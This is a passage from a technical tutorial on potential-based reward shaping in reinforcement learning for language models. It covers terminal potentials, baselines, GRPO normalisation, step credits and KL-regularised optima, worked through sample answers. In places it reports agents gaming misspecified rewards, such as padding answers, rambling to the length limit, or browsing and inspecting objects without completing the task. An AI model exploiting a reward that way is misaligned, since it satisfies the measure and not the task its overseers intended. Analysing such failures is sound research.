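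### How the episode ends

The penalty for standing still also cancels what an agent gains from a goal's potential, provided the episode never ends. Suppose an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to a goal with potential 10 at γ = 0.9 and stays there forever. It receives 9 for entering and −1 on each later step, and the later rewards add up to −9 after discounting. Training software usually ends the episode at the goal, so the agent avoids the penalties and keeps the 9.

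If the episode stops after T steps, the sum of the bonuses keeps both of its end terms:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is still the same for every policy, but the final potential Φ(s_T) depends on where the agent's actions lead. Unequal terminal potentials therefore act as a second outcome reward for reaching one ending instead of another.

Grześ illustrates this with two endings, each one move away from a state with potential 0. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no real reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent chooses the ending with no real reward. It makes the same choice for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

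Researchers took some time to find the right condition. The 1999 paper dealt with the bonus for moves out of the goal. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed setting the bonus to 0 for the move into the goal, but this leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the total. The three sample answers show the problem. Suppose the prompt has potential 0.5 and the potential of each unfinished prefix is the score of its latest step, as before, but the last step earns no bonus. S then totals 1.3, P 1.4 and W 0.4. The padded answer P scores higher than the short correct one because its extra steps raised the potential to 0.9 before the last step, and no later bonus cancels that gain.

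The condition in Grześ's 2017 paper is that the final state must have potential 0. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the run has built up, or adds back the shortfall if the potential has fallen below zero.

A variation on the sample answers shows the effect. Suppose the scorer misses the mistake in W and gives its last step 0.9, but gives the terse last step of S only 0.6. Suppose also that the designer multiplies all scores by 4 before using them as potentials, so the prompt has potential 2.

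| Answer | R | Bonuses if the ending keeps its score | R + F | Bonuses if the ending has potential 0 | R + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 1 | 1.2, −0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2, −3.2 | −1 |
| W (long, wrong) | 0 | 1.2, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 1.2, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, −3.6 | −2 |

If the final state keeps its potential, the wrong answer, W, gets a higher total reward than S. If the final potential is set to 0, W loses 3.6 in bonus on its last step and S loses only 3.2, because W had gained more before that. Both bonus totals are then −2, the negative of the prompt's potential, and S is ahead by exactly its outcome reward.

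The weight of 4 matters in this example. With no discounting, a wrong ending can earn more than a right one only if its potential is higher by more than 1, the value of a right answer. Scores between 0 and 1 with a weight below 1 can't produce a gap that large, so weak preservation holds even if the designer forgets the terminal condition. Exact invariance still fails, because right answers with higher final scores earn more than other right answers.

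Grześ applies the condition to every state where a run stops, including runs that hit a time limit. A state that ends one run can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue past it. For language models, answers cut off at the length limit therefore also need a terminal potential of 0. In the example, suppose the designer gives finished answers a potential of 0 but forgets truncated ones. If the limit cuts W off after its fifth step, W keeps its potential of 3.6 and totals 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. The short correct answer totals −1, so the model does best by rambling until it reaches the limit.

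With γ = 1, the endings may also share a potential other than 0, like the 9 at the goal in Klassen's example. With γ < 1, a shared nonzero potential can change which policy is best, because the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the length of the run. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every ending has potential 2. A wrong answer that takes one step has a leftover of 1.8. A right answer that takes ten steps totals about 1.09, from a discounted reward of 0.39 and a leftover of 0.70, so the wrong answer scores higher. Zero is the only constant that works at every discount factor, which is presumably why it became the convention.

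Wiewiora's equivalence leads to the same condition. No reward follows an ending, so its Q-value is always 0, and the head-start learner can't start it at a nonzero potential. The two learners therefore match on the last step only if the ending's potential is 0.

### Why adding a constant changes the speed of learning

Adding the same number to the potential of every unfinished state changes no preference between those states. It can still speed up learning or slow it down, as Müller and Kudenko show for Q-learning. If every entry of the table starts at the same value Q₀, the first update in a state moves an action's value towards r′ + γQ₀, where r′ is the shaped reward. The value rises only if

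r′ > (1 − γ)Q₀.

An action whose value rises becomes more attractive than untried ones, so the agent repeats it. If the starting values are badly matched to the rewards, the agent may repeat bad actions or drop good ones.

Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this with V\* as the potential, which gives optimal moves a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative reward. On a 25-by-25 grid, Q-learning that started from values of 1 or −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps. If the values start too high, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, even a poor action looks better than the untried ones, so the agent sticks with it. Starting from 0 worked but took a long time to stabilise, because an untried action looked exactly as good as an optimal one. Starting slightly below 0 fixed that.

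In large neural networks, setting the starting values is hard, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to it changes the bonus for every move between unfinished states by

(γ − 1) × b/(γ − 1) = b.

With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the potential lowers each of these rewards by 0.01, except the reward for the final move, which falls by 1 because the potential of every ending must stay at 0. The discounted changes over an episode add up to −1 whatever the agent does, so the optimal policy stays the same. But early in training every ending looks worse, and the agent may avoid finishing at all. A shift in the other direction makes every ending attractive, good or bad. Müller and Kudenko therefore expect their method to help less in short episodes and in tasks where the difference between endings matters. Producing a right or wrong answer is a task of the second kind. At γ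 = 1, the shift changes only the reward for the last step.

Their analysis also limits the scale of the potential. If the goal has a reward of 1, everything else has 0, and the table starts at 0, then reaching the goal looks good and other endings look bad only if all unfinished states have potentials between 0 and 1. An estimated chance of success meets this condition. The potentials in the example with weight 4 don't. The last step of the short correct answer has a shaped reward of 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, so a learner starting from zeros would at first treat a correct answer as a bad outcome.

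## What policy-gradient training does with a shaped reward, 2015 onwards

A potential can give a Q-learner a head start. Policy-gradient methods, which keep no table of values, sample solutions from the model and adjust its parameters in the direction

∇J = E[Σₜ Ψₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

Here J is the expected return and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes step aₜ after prefix sₜ. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest, so ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that makes the step more likely. The number Ψₜ scales that change, and a negative Ψₜ makes the step less likely. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several valid choices for Ψₜ. The most intuitive is the reward-to-go, the total reward from step t to the end of the solution.

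### Shaping acts as a baseline

With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 for every ending, the shaping bonuses from step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ). Shaping therefore changes Ψₜ from the reward-to-go Gₜ to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). If all endings share some other potential, this adds the same constant to every Ψₜ, which doesn't affect what follows.

The prefix is already fixed when the model chooses its next step, so Φ(s) is the same number for every option. Since π ∇log π = ∇π, its average contribution to the gradient is

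Σₐ π(a | s) Φ(s) ∇log π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. A baseline is a number that depends only on the prefix and is subtracted from Ψₜ. The expected gradient is the same for every baseline, and therefore for every potential.

Shaping with Φ changes only the noise in the updates. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong final step, each with probability 0.5, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the right one. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the right step and −0.5 for the wrong one, and multiplying it by R − Φ gives the update.

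| Potential of the prefix | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

If the potential equals the true chance of success, 0.5, every sample gives the same update, so there is no noise. If the potential is 2, the update from a right answer makes that answer less likely, and the updates point the right way only on average over many samples.

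Schulman and colleagues write that subtracting the policy's true value yields "almost the lowest possible variance", but another baseline can sometimes do better. If the model in the example were right 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.1 would remove all the noise, while the true value of 0.9 would make the updates noisier than using no baseline.

A potential can't guide a policy-gradient learner's exploration the way it guides a Q-learner's. At best, it makes the same average path less noisy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared shaping methods on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping sped up convergence only marginally but was much less sensitive to the scale of the bonus than ordinary shaping. Both findings are what one would expect of a bonus that acts mostly as a baseline, since rescaling a baseline doesn't change the average gradient.

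A baseline that varies from prefix to prefix is guaranteed to average out exactly only if the weight on each update doesn't depend on later steps. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's update by the answer's length, which the current step can influence, so such a baseline would not average out exactly.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Many policy-gradient methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value V(s) of each state under the current policy. Schulman and colleagues build their estimator from the quantity

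δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the shaped reward of step t with the critic as the potential. The 1999 proof compared optimal action values. They instead use the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Shaping lowers both Q and V by Φ(s), so the advantage is unchanged for every policy.

Generalised advantage estimation adds up the shaped rewards with an extra discount λ between 0 and 1:

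Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1 the critic's terms cancel down to −V(sₜ), a baseline, so the estimate is unbiased even if the critic is bad. Below 1, the discount on the shaped rewards is steeper than the γ in the shaping formula, and the cancellation is incomplete. With γ = 1, the critic's terms sum to

−V(sₜ) + (1 − λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + …].

Every term after the baseline depends on which steps the model takes, so the critic's errors now affect what the model learns. If the critic is exactly right, each later δ averages zero whatever the model did at step t, so discounting the later terms removes only noise.

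Schulman and colleagues accept some bias because the unbiased estimate is noisy. They trained simulated robots with up to 33 state dimensions. For a biped learning to run, λ between 0.96 and 0.99 gave the best results, while λ = 0 caused excessive bias and performed poorly. When the biped had to learn to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. However, a λ that suits a robot can greatly reduce the weight of the outcome reward in text. At λ = 0.95, the outcome reward reaches a token 100 positions before the end with a weight of about 0.006, so that token's credit depends almost entirely on the critic.

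Wiewiora's head-start result also has a counterpart here. If a designer shapes the rewards with some Φ and also lowers the critic's initial value by Φ(s) in every nonterminal state, the two changes cancel in δ, and the policy receives the same updates as without either. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the critic's initial values.

The critic can also overfit. Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic, because a critic that had memorised the latest returns would make every δ zero and leave the policy with no gradient. Memorisation is easy in text because long prefixes rarely repeat.

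### When each step is credited only with its own reward

At λ = 0, each step is credited only with its own shaped reward. For an unfinished solution with γ = 1, this credit is Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ). The second term is a baseline that drops out on average, so the update pushes the model towards the next prefix with the highest potential, regardless of what happens after it.

The three sample answers show the difference. As before, the prompt has potential 0.5, each unfinished prefix has a potential equal to the score of its latest step, and endings have potential 0.

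| Answer | Shaped reward-to-go at each step | Own shaped reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| P (padded, correct) | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| W (long, wrong) | −0.5, −0.8, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, −0.9 |

The right-hand column looks more sensible for W if the mistake is in its last step, because it does not penalise the first five steps. But if the mistake is in the first step and the scorer missed it, the reward-to-go makes that step less likely, while one-step credit makes it more likely, by as much as the sound first step of S. One-step credit then penalises only the last step, which could not have made the answer right. If the scorer had given W's first step a slightly higher score than S's, training with one-step credit would have favoured W's, which leads to the wrong answer.

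One-step credit matches the outcome objective if Φ(s) is the current model's true chance of success from s. Then Φ(sₜ₊₁) is the expected outcome of taking the step, and the average update is the same as with the reward-to-go. An error in Φ is harmless only if it is the same for every possible next step from a given prefix. Even a perfect Φ goes out of date, because the model's chance of success changes as it learns. Unless Φ is retrained, the model ends up optimising an estimate of what an earlier model could do.

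Schulman and colleagues warn that such bias can lead training to a solution that isn't even a local optimum, even with unlimited samples. They also note that one-step methods succeeded with careful tuning in concurrent work, though on control problems with far fewer dimensions.

### Exact shaping has no effect under plain GRPO

GRPO has no critic. It gives every token of an answer the same advantage (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*). Adding shaping bonuses to the reward lowers every total in the group by Φ(prompt), and subtracting the group mean removes this constant.

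Shaping leaves the advantages of S, P and W, for example, at 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The advantages are unchanged in every sampled group, not just on average, so shaping doesn't reduce noise, which is its one benefit for other policy-gradient methods.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes any positive rescaling of the reward. Skalse and Abate's result implies that, for a given prompt in text generation, shaping and rescaling are the only reward changes that preserve the ranking of all policies. A step reward added to an answer's total can therefore influence GRPO only by changing how policies rank.

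GRPO gives a kind of step credit without any step reward. When several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, those tokens receive the advantages of all those answers. Sullivan and Koller prove that this is equivalent to crediting the shared prefix with the average outcome of the answers that contain it, provided the loss weights all tokens equally and each batch is used for one update. That average is a sampled estimate of the current model's chance of success from the prefix, which is the potential that one-step credit needs.

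This estimate can still be misleading in a small group. If S and W opened with the same line and P did not, that line would receive a total of 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.70 and become less likely, even though a right answer contains it. Sullivan and Koller's modified version, λ-GRPO, corrects for how many answers share each prefix. It outperformed standard GRPO on their reasoning benchmarks and reached its peak faster.

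### What GRPO's normalisation optimises

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective even when there are no step rewards. Let p be the pass rate, the model's chance of answering a given prompt correctly. In a large group the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation to √(p(1 − p)). The expected update is then

E[(R − p) ∇log π] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

where π is the probability of the whole answer. The p in the numerator is a baseline and drops out, and E[R ∇log π] is the gradient of the pass rate. Because 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2·arcsin√p, Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO implicitly maximises 2·arcsin√p. They credit *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) with noting this earlier.

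For a single prompt, this doesn't change which policy is best, because the arcsine increases with p, but over several prompts it can. Suppose one model has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5 on two prompts, and another has 0.99 and 0.4. The first has the higher average pass rate (0.70 against 0.695), but the second has the higher arcsine total (4.31 against 4.07), so GRPO's implicit objective favours the second. If no model can solve every prompt, the best policy under outcome-only GRPO may therefore differ from the one that maximises accuracy.

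The formula describes large groups, though, and Yao and colleagues used groups of five. If k of G answers are right, the expected update is ∇p multiplied by the weight √(k(G − k)) / (G p(1 − p)). Averaged over k for groups of five, this weight is about 2.0 at a pass rate of 1% and 1.7 at 50%, compared with 10 and 2 under the large-group formula. In groups of five, GRPO therefore comes close to maximising the plain pass rate, and the arcsine distortion matters mainly for much larger groups.

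A reward term added before normalisation runs into a problem at any group size. If each answer's total is R + F, the expected update in a large group is

∇(p + E[F]) / SD(R + F).

The added term is divided by the same standard deviation as the outcome reward, so its effective weight varies across prompts and during training. It also changes that standard deviation, which changes the weight of the outcome reward. Yao and colleagues derive this for a penalty on distance from a reference policy, but the algebra is the same for summed step rewards.

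The effect is largest when all answers in a group have the same outcome. GRPO then gets no signal from R, and implementations usually skip the prompt. Suppose a developer deducts 0.01 per step, which looked harmless in the earlier comparison of S, P and W. In a group with one S and one P, both correct, the totals are 0.98 and 0.96. The mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are 1 and −1. A difference of 0.02 therefore gives the same advantages as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would in another group of two. A deduction of 0.0001 per step would also give these advantages, apart from the effect of the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

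If every answer is wrong, a summed PRM score still makes the highest-scoring one more likely, however small its weight. A weight that keeps the right answer's total reward highest therefore does not stop GRPO from reinforcing wrong answers during training.

When Yao and colleagues added their penalty to the reward before normalisation, training collapsed for all three models they tried, which had 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. They attribute this to the non-linear arcsine objective. That objective is nearly linear in groups of five, so the rescaling seems a likelier cause, though the experiments don't separate the two.

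### Adding step credits to the advantage

Some developers leave the reward alone and add a step credit to the advantage after GRPO has normalised it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a scorer on pairs of better and worse attempts at a task. The reward for a step is proportional to

log(probability of the step under the scorer / probability under the current model).

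They standardise these rewards over all the steps in the group and add them, with a weight α, to the usual outcome advantage. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask a general-purpose model whether each step made progress and combine the scores in much the same way.

The 1999 theorem does not directly cover either method, because it compares total returns, whereas here each step receives only its own credit, as in one-step training. Fan and colleagues describe theirs as "an auxiliary objective, not a potential-based shaping term" and say that it can change what the policy converges to. The credit is safe if, on average, it is proportional to the current policy's true advantage for each step, with the same factor throughout the prompt. The combined update then points in the same direction as the outcome gradient for that prompt.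 Liu and colleagues' credit generally lacks this property. On its own, it would pull the model towards the scorer's distribution over steps, whether or not that improved outcomes.

Standardising the scores can also give a mistaken scorer more influence. Suppose all answers to a prompt have four steps, three of which always score 0.7. At the remaining step, half the answers take the right option, which scores 0.5, and half take the wrong one, which scores 0.9. Adding the raw scores to the outcome reward gives right answers 3.6 and wrong ones 3.0, so the right option still has the higher total. Standardised over all steps, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the right option gets a credit of −2 and the wrong one 2. Their outcome advantages are 1 and −1. With a weight of 1 on the step credit, the combined credit is −1 for the right option and 1 for the wrong one, so training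 moves towards the wrong answer. A weight below 0.5 would prevent this.

When all answers in a group are right, the outcome advantage is zero and only the step credit drives the update. A model that already answers every prompt correctly can therefore keep changing towards steps that the scorer rates higher. Step credit is useful early in training, when all attempts in a group may fail and the outcome advantage is again zero. In Fan and colleagues' first iteration, all attempts failed in 9 of 16 task groups on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Step credits still provided a training signal in those groups.

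Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 86.5% on WebShop with their step credits and 77.4% for the same method without them, averaged over three runs, though they selected the best validation score for each method. Fan and colleagues, who trained a smaller model, raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. These gains show that the credits helped within a fixed training budget, but they do not show whether the best policy under the combined update is also the best one for the task.

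In Fan and colleagues' first design for WebShop, each step's score was compared with the average over all steps. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored low while searching and going back scored high. The resulting credit taught the agent to browse more and buy less, although an episode can succeed only with a purchase. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of its kind, such as one purchase with another. The number subtracted then depends on the action, so it is not a baseline in the policy-gradient sense, and subtracting it changes the expected gradient. They intended this change because they left the choice between kinds of action to the outcome reward.

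They also replaced the scorer with a rule that credited any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 iterations, it succeeded in 11.4% of episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO without step credits and 72.1% with the original scorer. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

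## Shaping when the objective penalises distance from a reference policy

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model's mathematics while damaging its other abilities, so many training methods penalise the model for drifting from its original version. Without this penalty, many policies are usually optimal, and a small step reward may leave the best answers unchanged. The penalty makes exactly one distribution over answers optimal. Potential-based shaping preserves that distribution, but any bonus whose total differs between two answers changes it, and the size of the change can be calculated with a short formula.

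### The penalised objective and its optimum

The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. The usual measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all complete answers y to a prompt. The divergence is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π favours answers that the reference rarely writes. The KL-regularised objective is

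J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the positive number β sets the price of drifting. (Several papers write β for what is 1/β here.)

To find the optimum, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into J and combining the logarithms leaves

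J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) gives much the same derivation line by line, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves uniqueness for a version that caps the divergence instead of penalising it.

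Suppose the reference policy gives the three sample answers S, P and W probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and β = 0.5. The outcome reward multiplies the weight of each right answer by e² ≈ 7.4. The weights become 3.69, 1.48 and 0.30, which normalise to 67.5%, 27.0% and 5.5%, so accuracy rises from 70% to 94.5%. The optimum still includes the wrong answer, W, because removing it would increase the penalty by more than it would increase the expected reward. A policy that never produces W and keeps S and P in the reference's proportions has J = 0.82, compared with 0.85 for π\*. S and P have the same outcome reward, so the penalty determines the split between them, which stays at the reference's ratio of 5 to 2.

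Entropy regularisation, an older relative of this objective, adds β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that KL regularisation reduces to it, up to a constant, if the reference chooses uniformly among actions. An entropy bonus with no reference model would work badly for text, because every possible text would start with equal weight and a right answer would gain only the factor of 7.4. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by the vocabulary size, often tens of thousands, so nearly all the probability would go to gibberish close to the length limit.

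### The same optimum, one step at a time

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log ratio in the penalty is a sum over steps. The model therefore pays at each step for choosing differently from the reference, and the choice of a next step is a small version of the whole problem. If Q(s, a) is the worth of step a at prefix s, including everything that follows, the same algebra gives

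π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β),

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

The soft value V(s) takes the place of the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation. The rest of the equation looks familiar:

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for the step. Together these lines form the soft Bellman equation. In text generation, finished answers have V = 0, and the other values follow by working backwards to the prompt.

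Suppose γ = 1, and S and P share their first step while W starts differently. Every continuation of the shared step is right, so V = 1 after it, while V = 0 after W's first step. At the prompt, the shared step has weight 0.7e² = 5.17 and W's first step has weight 0.3, so the shared step gets 94.5% of the probability, as before.

The two calculations always agree when γ = 1. When we multiply the step probabilities along an answer, each intermediate soft value appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = exp(V/β) and V is the soft value at the prompt.

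*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) applies this backward recursion to a simplified language model whose next token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens. The reward is a sum of local rewards, like a sum of step scores. The optimal step probabilities vary with position in the text, even though the reference's do not, because fewer rewards remain near the end. Far from the end of a long text, the optimal probabilities settle to fixed values.

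### Why a potential still cancels

Suppose the potential-based bonus F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward, and let Q and V solve the original soft Bellman equation. Try Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as the new action value. Lowering every action value at s by the same number multiplies each term of the sum inside V(s) by exp(−Φ(s)/β), so the soft value also falls by exactly Φ(s), to V̂(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Then

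Q̂(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)] − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV̂(s′)],

which is the soft Bellman equation with the bonus included. The optimal policy depends only on the difference Q − V, and Φ(s) drops out of it.

If the prompt in the example has potential 0.5, both first steps have potential 0.8, and finished answers have potential 0, shaping lowers the value of the shared step at the prompt from 1 to 0.5 and that of W's opening from 0 to −0.5. The weights become 0.7e¹ = 1.90 and 0.3e⁻¹ = 0.11, so the shared step still gets 94.5% of the probability.

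Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a proof of this kind for entropy regularisation. Later that year, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, stated a theorem for any reference policy that gives every action a positive probability. They assume a discount factor below 1, a bounded reward and a bounded potential. The theorem has two halves:

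- **Sufficiency:** adding F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.
- **Necessity:** any bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged must have this form.

Adamczyk and colleagues derive the first half differently. They consider a task whose only reward is Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), the bonus with its sign reversed. Its optimal policy is the reference, because no deviation from the reference earns enough reward to offset the penalty. Subtracting this task's reward from the original reward therefore changes the values but not the optimal policy.

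They also show that shaping lowers every policy's regularised value by Φ(s), since the penalty does not depend on the reward, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, as in the 1999 theorem. Their theorem excludes γ = 1, the usual setting for text generation, though they note that simple proofs exist for that case. With a length limit, the backward calculation has finitely many steps and one solution, so the proof above applies directly. Finished and truncated answers must still have potential 0, or any shared value when γ = 1.

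The necessity half is stronger than its counterpart from 1999, which says that a bonus of another form changes the optimum in some task chosen to expose it. With the penalty, such a bonus changes the optimum in the designer's own task. An unregularised optimum shows only which actions are best, whereas the probabilities of a regularised one also show by how much:

β log[π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s).

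Suppose a bonus F leaves π\* unchanged but changes the soft value from V to V′, and each action leads to one known next state. The right-hand side must then be the same with and without the bonus, so

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + F + γV′(s′) − V′(s).

Solving for F gives γU(s′) − U(s) with U = V − V′, which is a potential-based bonus.

Adamczyk and colleagues take the necessity half from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and state it too broadly for environments with random transitions. In those environments, redistributing reward among next states, as Skalse and colleagues describe, also leaves the optimum unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Cao and colleagues assumed rewards that depend only on the state and action, so their result doesn't cover redistribution. Redistribution has no effect in text, so the necessity half holds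 there for every transition that can occur.

Rescaling the reward changes the optimal policy under this penalty, though it never does so without regularisation. Gleave and Toyer note that multiplying the reward by more than 1 tends to make the optimal policy less random. Doubling R has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, and in the example it lowers the chance of W from 5.5% to 0.8%.

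Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour, but this invariance means that many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that, under entropy regularisation, the logarithm of the observed policy is always one such reward, and so is every shaped version of it. Choosing among them requires an extra assumption, such as a known reward for one action in each state. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between two policies in the same environment, since shaping shifts both values equally, but it does matter if the transitions or the discount factor change.

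### A more informative potential

When γ = 1 and there is no penalty, the optimal value V\* is 1 for almost every unfinished prefix, so it makes a poor potential for reasoning steps. The soft value is more useful. Let p(s) be the reference model's chance of a right answer if it continues from prefix s. With a right-or-wrong outcome reward and γ = 1, exp(V(s)/β) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference's continuations, so

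V(s) = β log[1 + p(s)(e^(1/β) − 1)].

At β = 0.5, prefixes with p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have soft values of 0.25, 0.72 and 0.95, so a step that raises the reference's chance of success earns a positive bonus. As β grows, V(s) approaches p(s). As β shrinks, V(s) approaches 1 wherever p(s) is above zero, which is the uninformative V\* again.

With this potential, the shaped soft value is zero at every prefix, so the optimal probability of a step is its reference probability times exp(bonus/β). The bonus on the last step includes the outcome reward. An accurate estimate of p(s) stays accurate throughout training because p(s), unlike the current model's chance of success, does not change.

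Adamczyk and colleagues tested soft values as potentials in small mazes, using the values from the task of reaching one corner to shape the task of reaching another. The iterative solver then converged sooner, and the improvement grew with the size of the maze. These calculations used exact knowledge of the maze, so they provide little evidence about training a language model from samples.

### How far any other bonus moves the optimum

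Let B(y) be the total bonus that answer y collects. With γ = 1, adding it to the outcome reward multiplies the weight of each answer by exp(B(y)/β). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) writes the new optimum as the old one times this factor, renormalised. For any two answers y₁ and y₂, the normalising constants cancel, so the logarithm of their odds shifts by

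[B(y₁) − B(y₂)] / β.

The optimum therefore stays the same only if every answer that the reference can write collects the same total bonus.

The table applies this formula to the three answers at β = 0.5. The potential of each prefix is again the score of its latest step, and the potential of the prompt is 0.5.

| Bonus added to the outcome reward | Total bonus for S, P, W | S | P | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
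| None | 0, 0, 0 | 67.5% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Shaping, finished answers have potential 0 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 67.5% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Deduction of 0.01 per step | −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 | 68.5% | 26.3% | 5.1% |
| Shaping, finished answers keep their last score | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 69.2% | 27.7% | 3.1% |
| Shaping, no bonus for the last step | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 63.0% | 30.8% | 6.2% |
| Step scores summed, weight 0.1 | 0.17, 0.35, 0.5 | 57.8% | 33.1% | 9.1% |
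| Step scores summed, weight 1 | 1.7, 3.5, 5.0 | 1.3% | 19.4% | 79.2% |

If a finished answer's potential is its last score rather than zero, shaping makes W rarer, because the scorer gave W's last step 0.6 and the right answers' last steps 0.9. The log-odds of W against each right answer fall by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the scorer had rated W's last step above those of the right answers, shaping would have made W more common.

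Without the penalty, the summed scores at weight 0.1 are 1.17, 1.35 and 0.5, so an optimal policy always writes P and never writes W. The bonus therefore does not reduce accuracy. With the penalty, the bonus raises W's share from 5.5% to 9.1% and lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The deduction of 0.01 per step has a larger effect without the penalty, removing P from the optimal set, than with it, when P's share falls by less than one percentage point.

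Any bonus that differs between answers changes the optimal policy here, but small differences have a small effect. If the total bonuses of all answers lie within a range of width d, the bonus changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of exp(d/β). Weak preservation is equivalent to exact invariance because the optimal policy is unique.

When the summed scores are added at full weight, the optimum is a model that is right only 20.8% of the time, compared with 70% for the untrained reference. Under the original objective, this model has J = −0.15, while the reference, which incurs no penalty, has J = 0.70.

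A step reward can also be treated as a change to the reference policy. Adamczyk and colleagues show that replacing the reference π₀ with π₁ has the same effect on the optimal policy as adding β log(π₁/π₀) to the reward for each step. Summing the scores is equivalent to training on the outcome reward alone with a reference policy that writes W 96.6% of the time.

Similar shifts occur when developers only select among samples. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, in their simplified model, the divergence per token between the best-of-n distribution and the KL-regularised one shrinks to zero as answers get longer. The result requires n to grow exponentially with answer length, and the total divergence may still grow, so it is only a rough guide to selecting among 16 or 64 answers. Potential-based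 shaping never changes the selection, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's reward.

### Large and small β

β divides both R and the bonus, so it cannot weaken a misleading step reward without also weakening the outcome reward. The table gives the chance of a right answer at the optimum.

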